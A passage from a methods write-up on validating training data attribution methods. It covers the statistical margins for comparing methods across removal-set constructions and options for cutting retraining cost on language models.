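The removal sets contain 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. The four kinds are uniformly random sets, clusters around 100 different centres, a class-matched control for each cluster, and high-influence sets. For the high-influence sets, the researcher picks 20 queries and ranks the training images by their similarity to each query in a separate pretrained network. The researcher then builds one set of each size for each query and measures each set's effect on its own query.

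This table shows roughly how large a difference in correlation must be before we can distinguish it from chance. It assumes measured correlations near 0.7, a single query, independent sets, and sampling errors that correlate at 0.5 between methods tested on the same sets.

| Comparison | Sets | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods, one construction, one size | 20 | ±0.23 |
| Two methods, one construction, averaged over sizes | 100 | ±0.10 |
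| Two methods, averaged over all constructions | 400 | ±0.05 |
| One method on two constructions | 100 of each | ±0.15 |
| Change in one method's lead over another between two constructions | 100 of each | ±0.15 |

The plan could therefore detect that a method leads by 0.1 on random sets and trails by 0.1 on clusters, because its lead changes by 0.2. It couldn't confirm a lead of 0.02 on any type of set. For one construction, it would estimate the slope to within about 20%, which is enough to detect that a method underestimates every effect by half, but not by 5%. Averaging over many queries narrows these margins somewhat, but correcting for noise widens them. If noise limits the correlation to 0.68, the correction divides both the score and its margin by 0.68.

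The high-influence sets provide less information than the table suggests, because all 100 come from 20 queries. Even after averaging over sizes, their margin for comparing two methods is ±0.23 in the worst case. Each query has only one set at each size, so they can't be used to test whether a method can rank several high-influence sets for the same query. They also have no controls of their own, so their measured effect includes the effect of any class imbalance.

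The smallest random sets are a poor use of training runs. With a limit of 0.18 and only 20 sets, their correlations would be almost entirely noise. The researcher could use those 60 runs to build controls for the high-influence sets or to add random sets at 20%, where the limit is 0.60. The smallest controls are still worth keeping because the researcher can average over 20 of them to estimate the shift from class balance, even if noise hides the differences between individual sets.

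### When each retraining is expensive

For a language model, 1,200 training runs may be impractical. The first thing to cut is the range of removal-set sizes. Keeping only the size closest to the intended use reduces the plan to 240 runs, but it won't show how accuracy changes with size. Ilyas and Engstrom found that even MAGIC, which was nearly perfect when they deleted 1% of the data, became less accurate as they approached 20%, so a result for one size shouldn't be assumed to hold for others.

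The researcher can drop the third seed next, which leaves 160 runs. At the noise ratio measured for GPT-2, this lowers the limit for random halves only from 0.94 to 0.91. After that, the researcher can drop the constructions that least resemble the intended use. Keeping only the clusters and their controls leaves 80 runs. The number of sets per construction should be reduced last, because with ten sets the margin for comparing two methods grows to about ±0.33. Cutting queries saves almost no compute, because they all use the same retrained models.

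The second seed matters even when the researcher only fine-tunes a model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that repeated a fine-tuning run and changed only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. The variation between runs was about twice the ±3.4 percentage points of sampling error expected from a benchmark with 1,000 questions. Some differences between training recipes that the project had reported earlier were too small for it to measure reliably.

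If training with even two seeds takes too much compute, the final checkpoints of a single run are a partial substitute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses the variation between them to estimate noise in large language models, because retraining such models with new seeds takes too much compute. Averaging a query's loss over these checkpoints removes some of the noise, but not a difference that lasts through the whole run.

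For the largest models, researchers often use other tests instead of deletion. *LoRIF* includes retraining tests on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, but for a model with 70 billion it reports tail-patch scores. These measure how much a query's probability rises after a little extra training on the examples that a method ranks highest. Tail-patch scores take much less compute than retraining, but they test the effect of seeing examples again and don't show whether the method can predict the effect of removing them.

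Researchers can also avoid much of the retraining by using published results. Deng and colleagues provide retrained models, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* provides the outputs of GPT-2 models trained on 400 random halves of WikiText-2 with 20 seeds each, a total of 8,000 runs. A researcher who uses the same data and training settings can reuse these random sets and train new models only for clusters and their controls.
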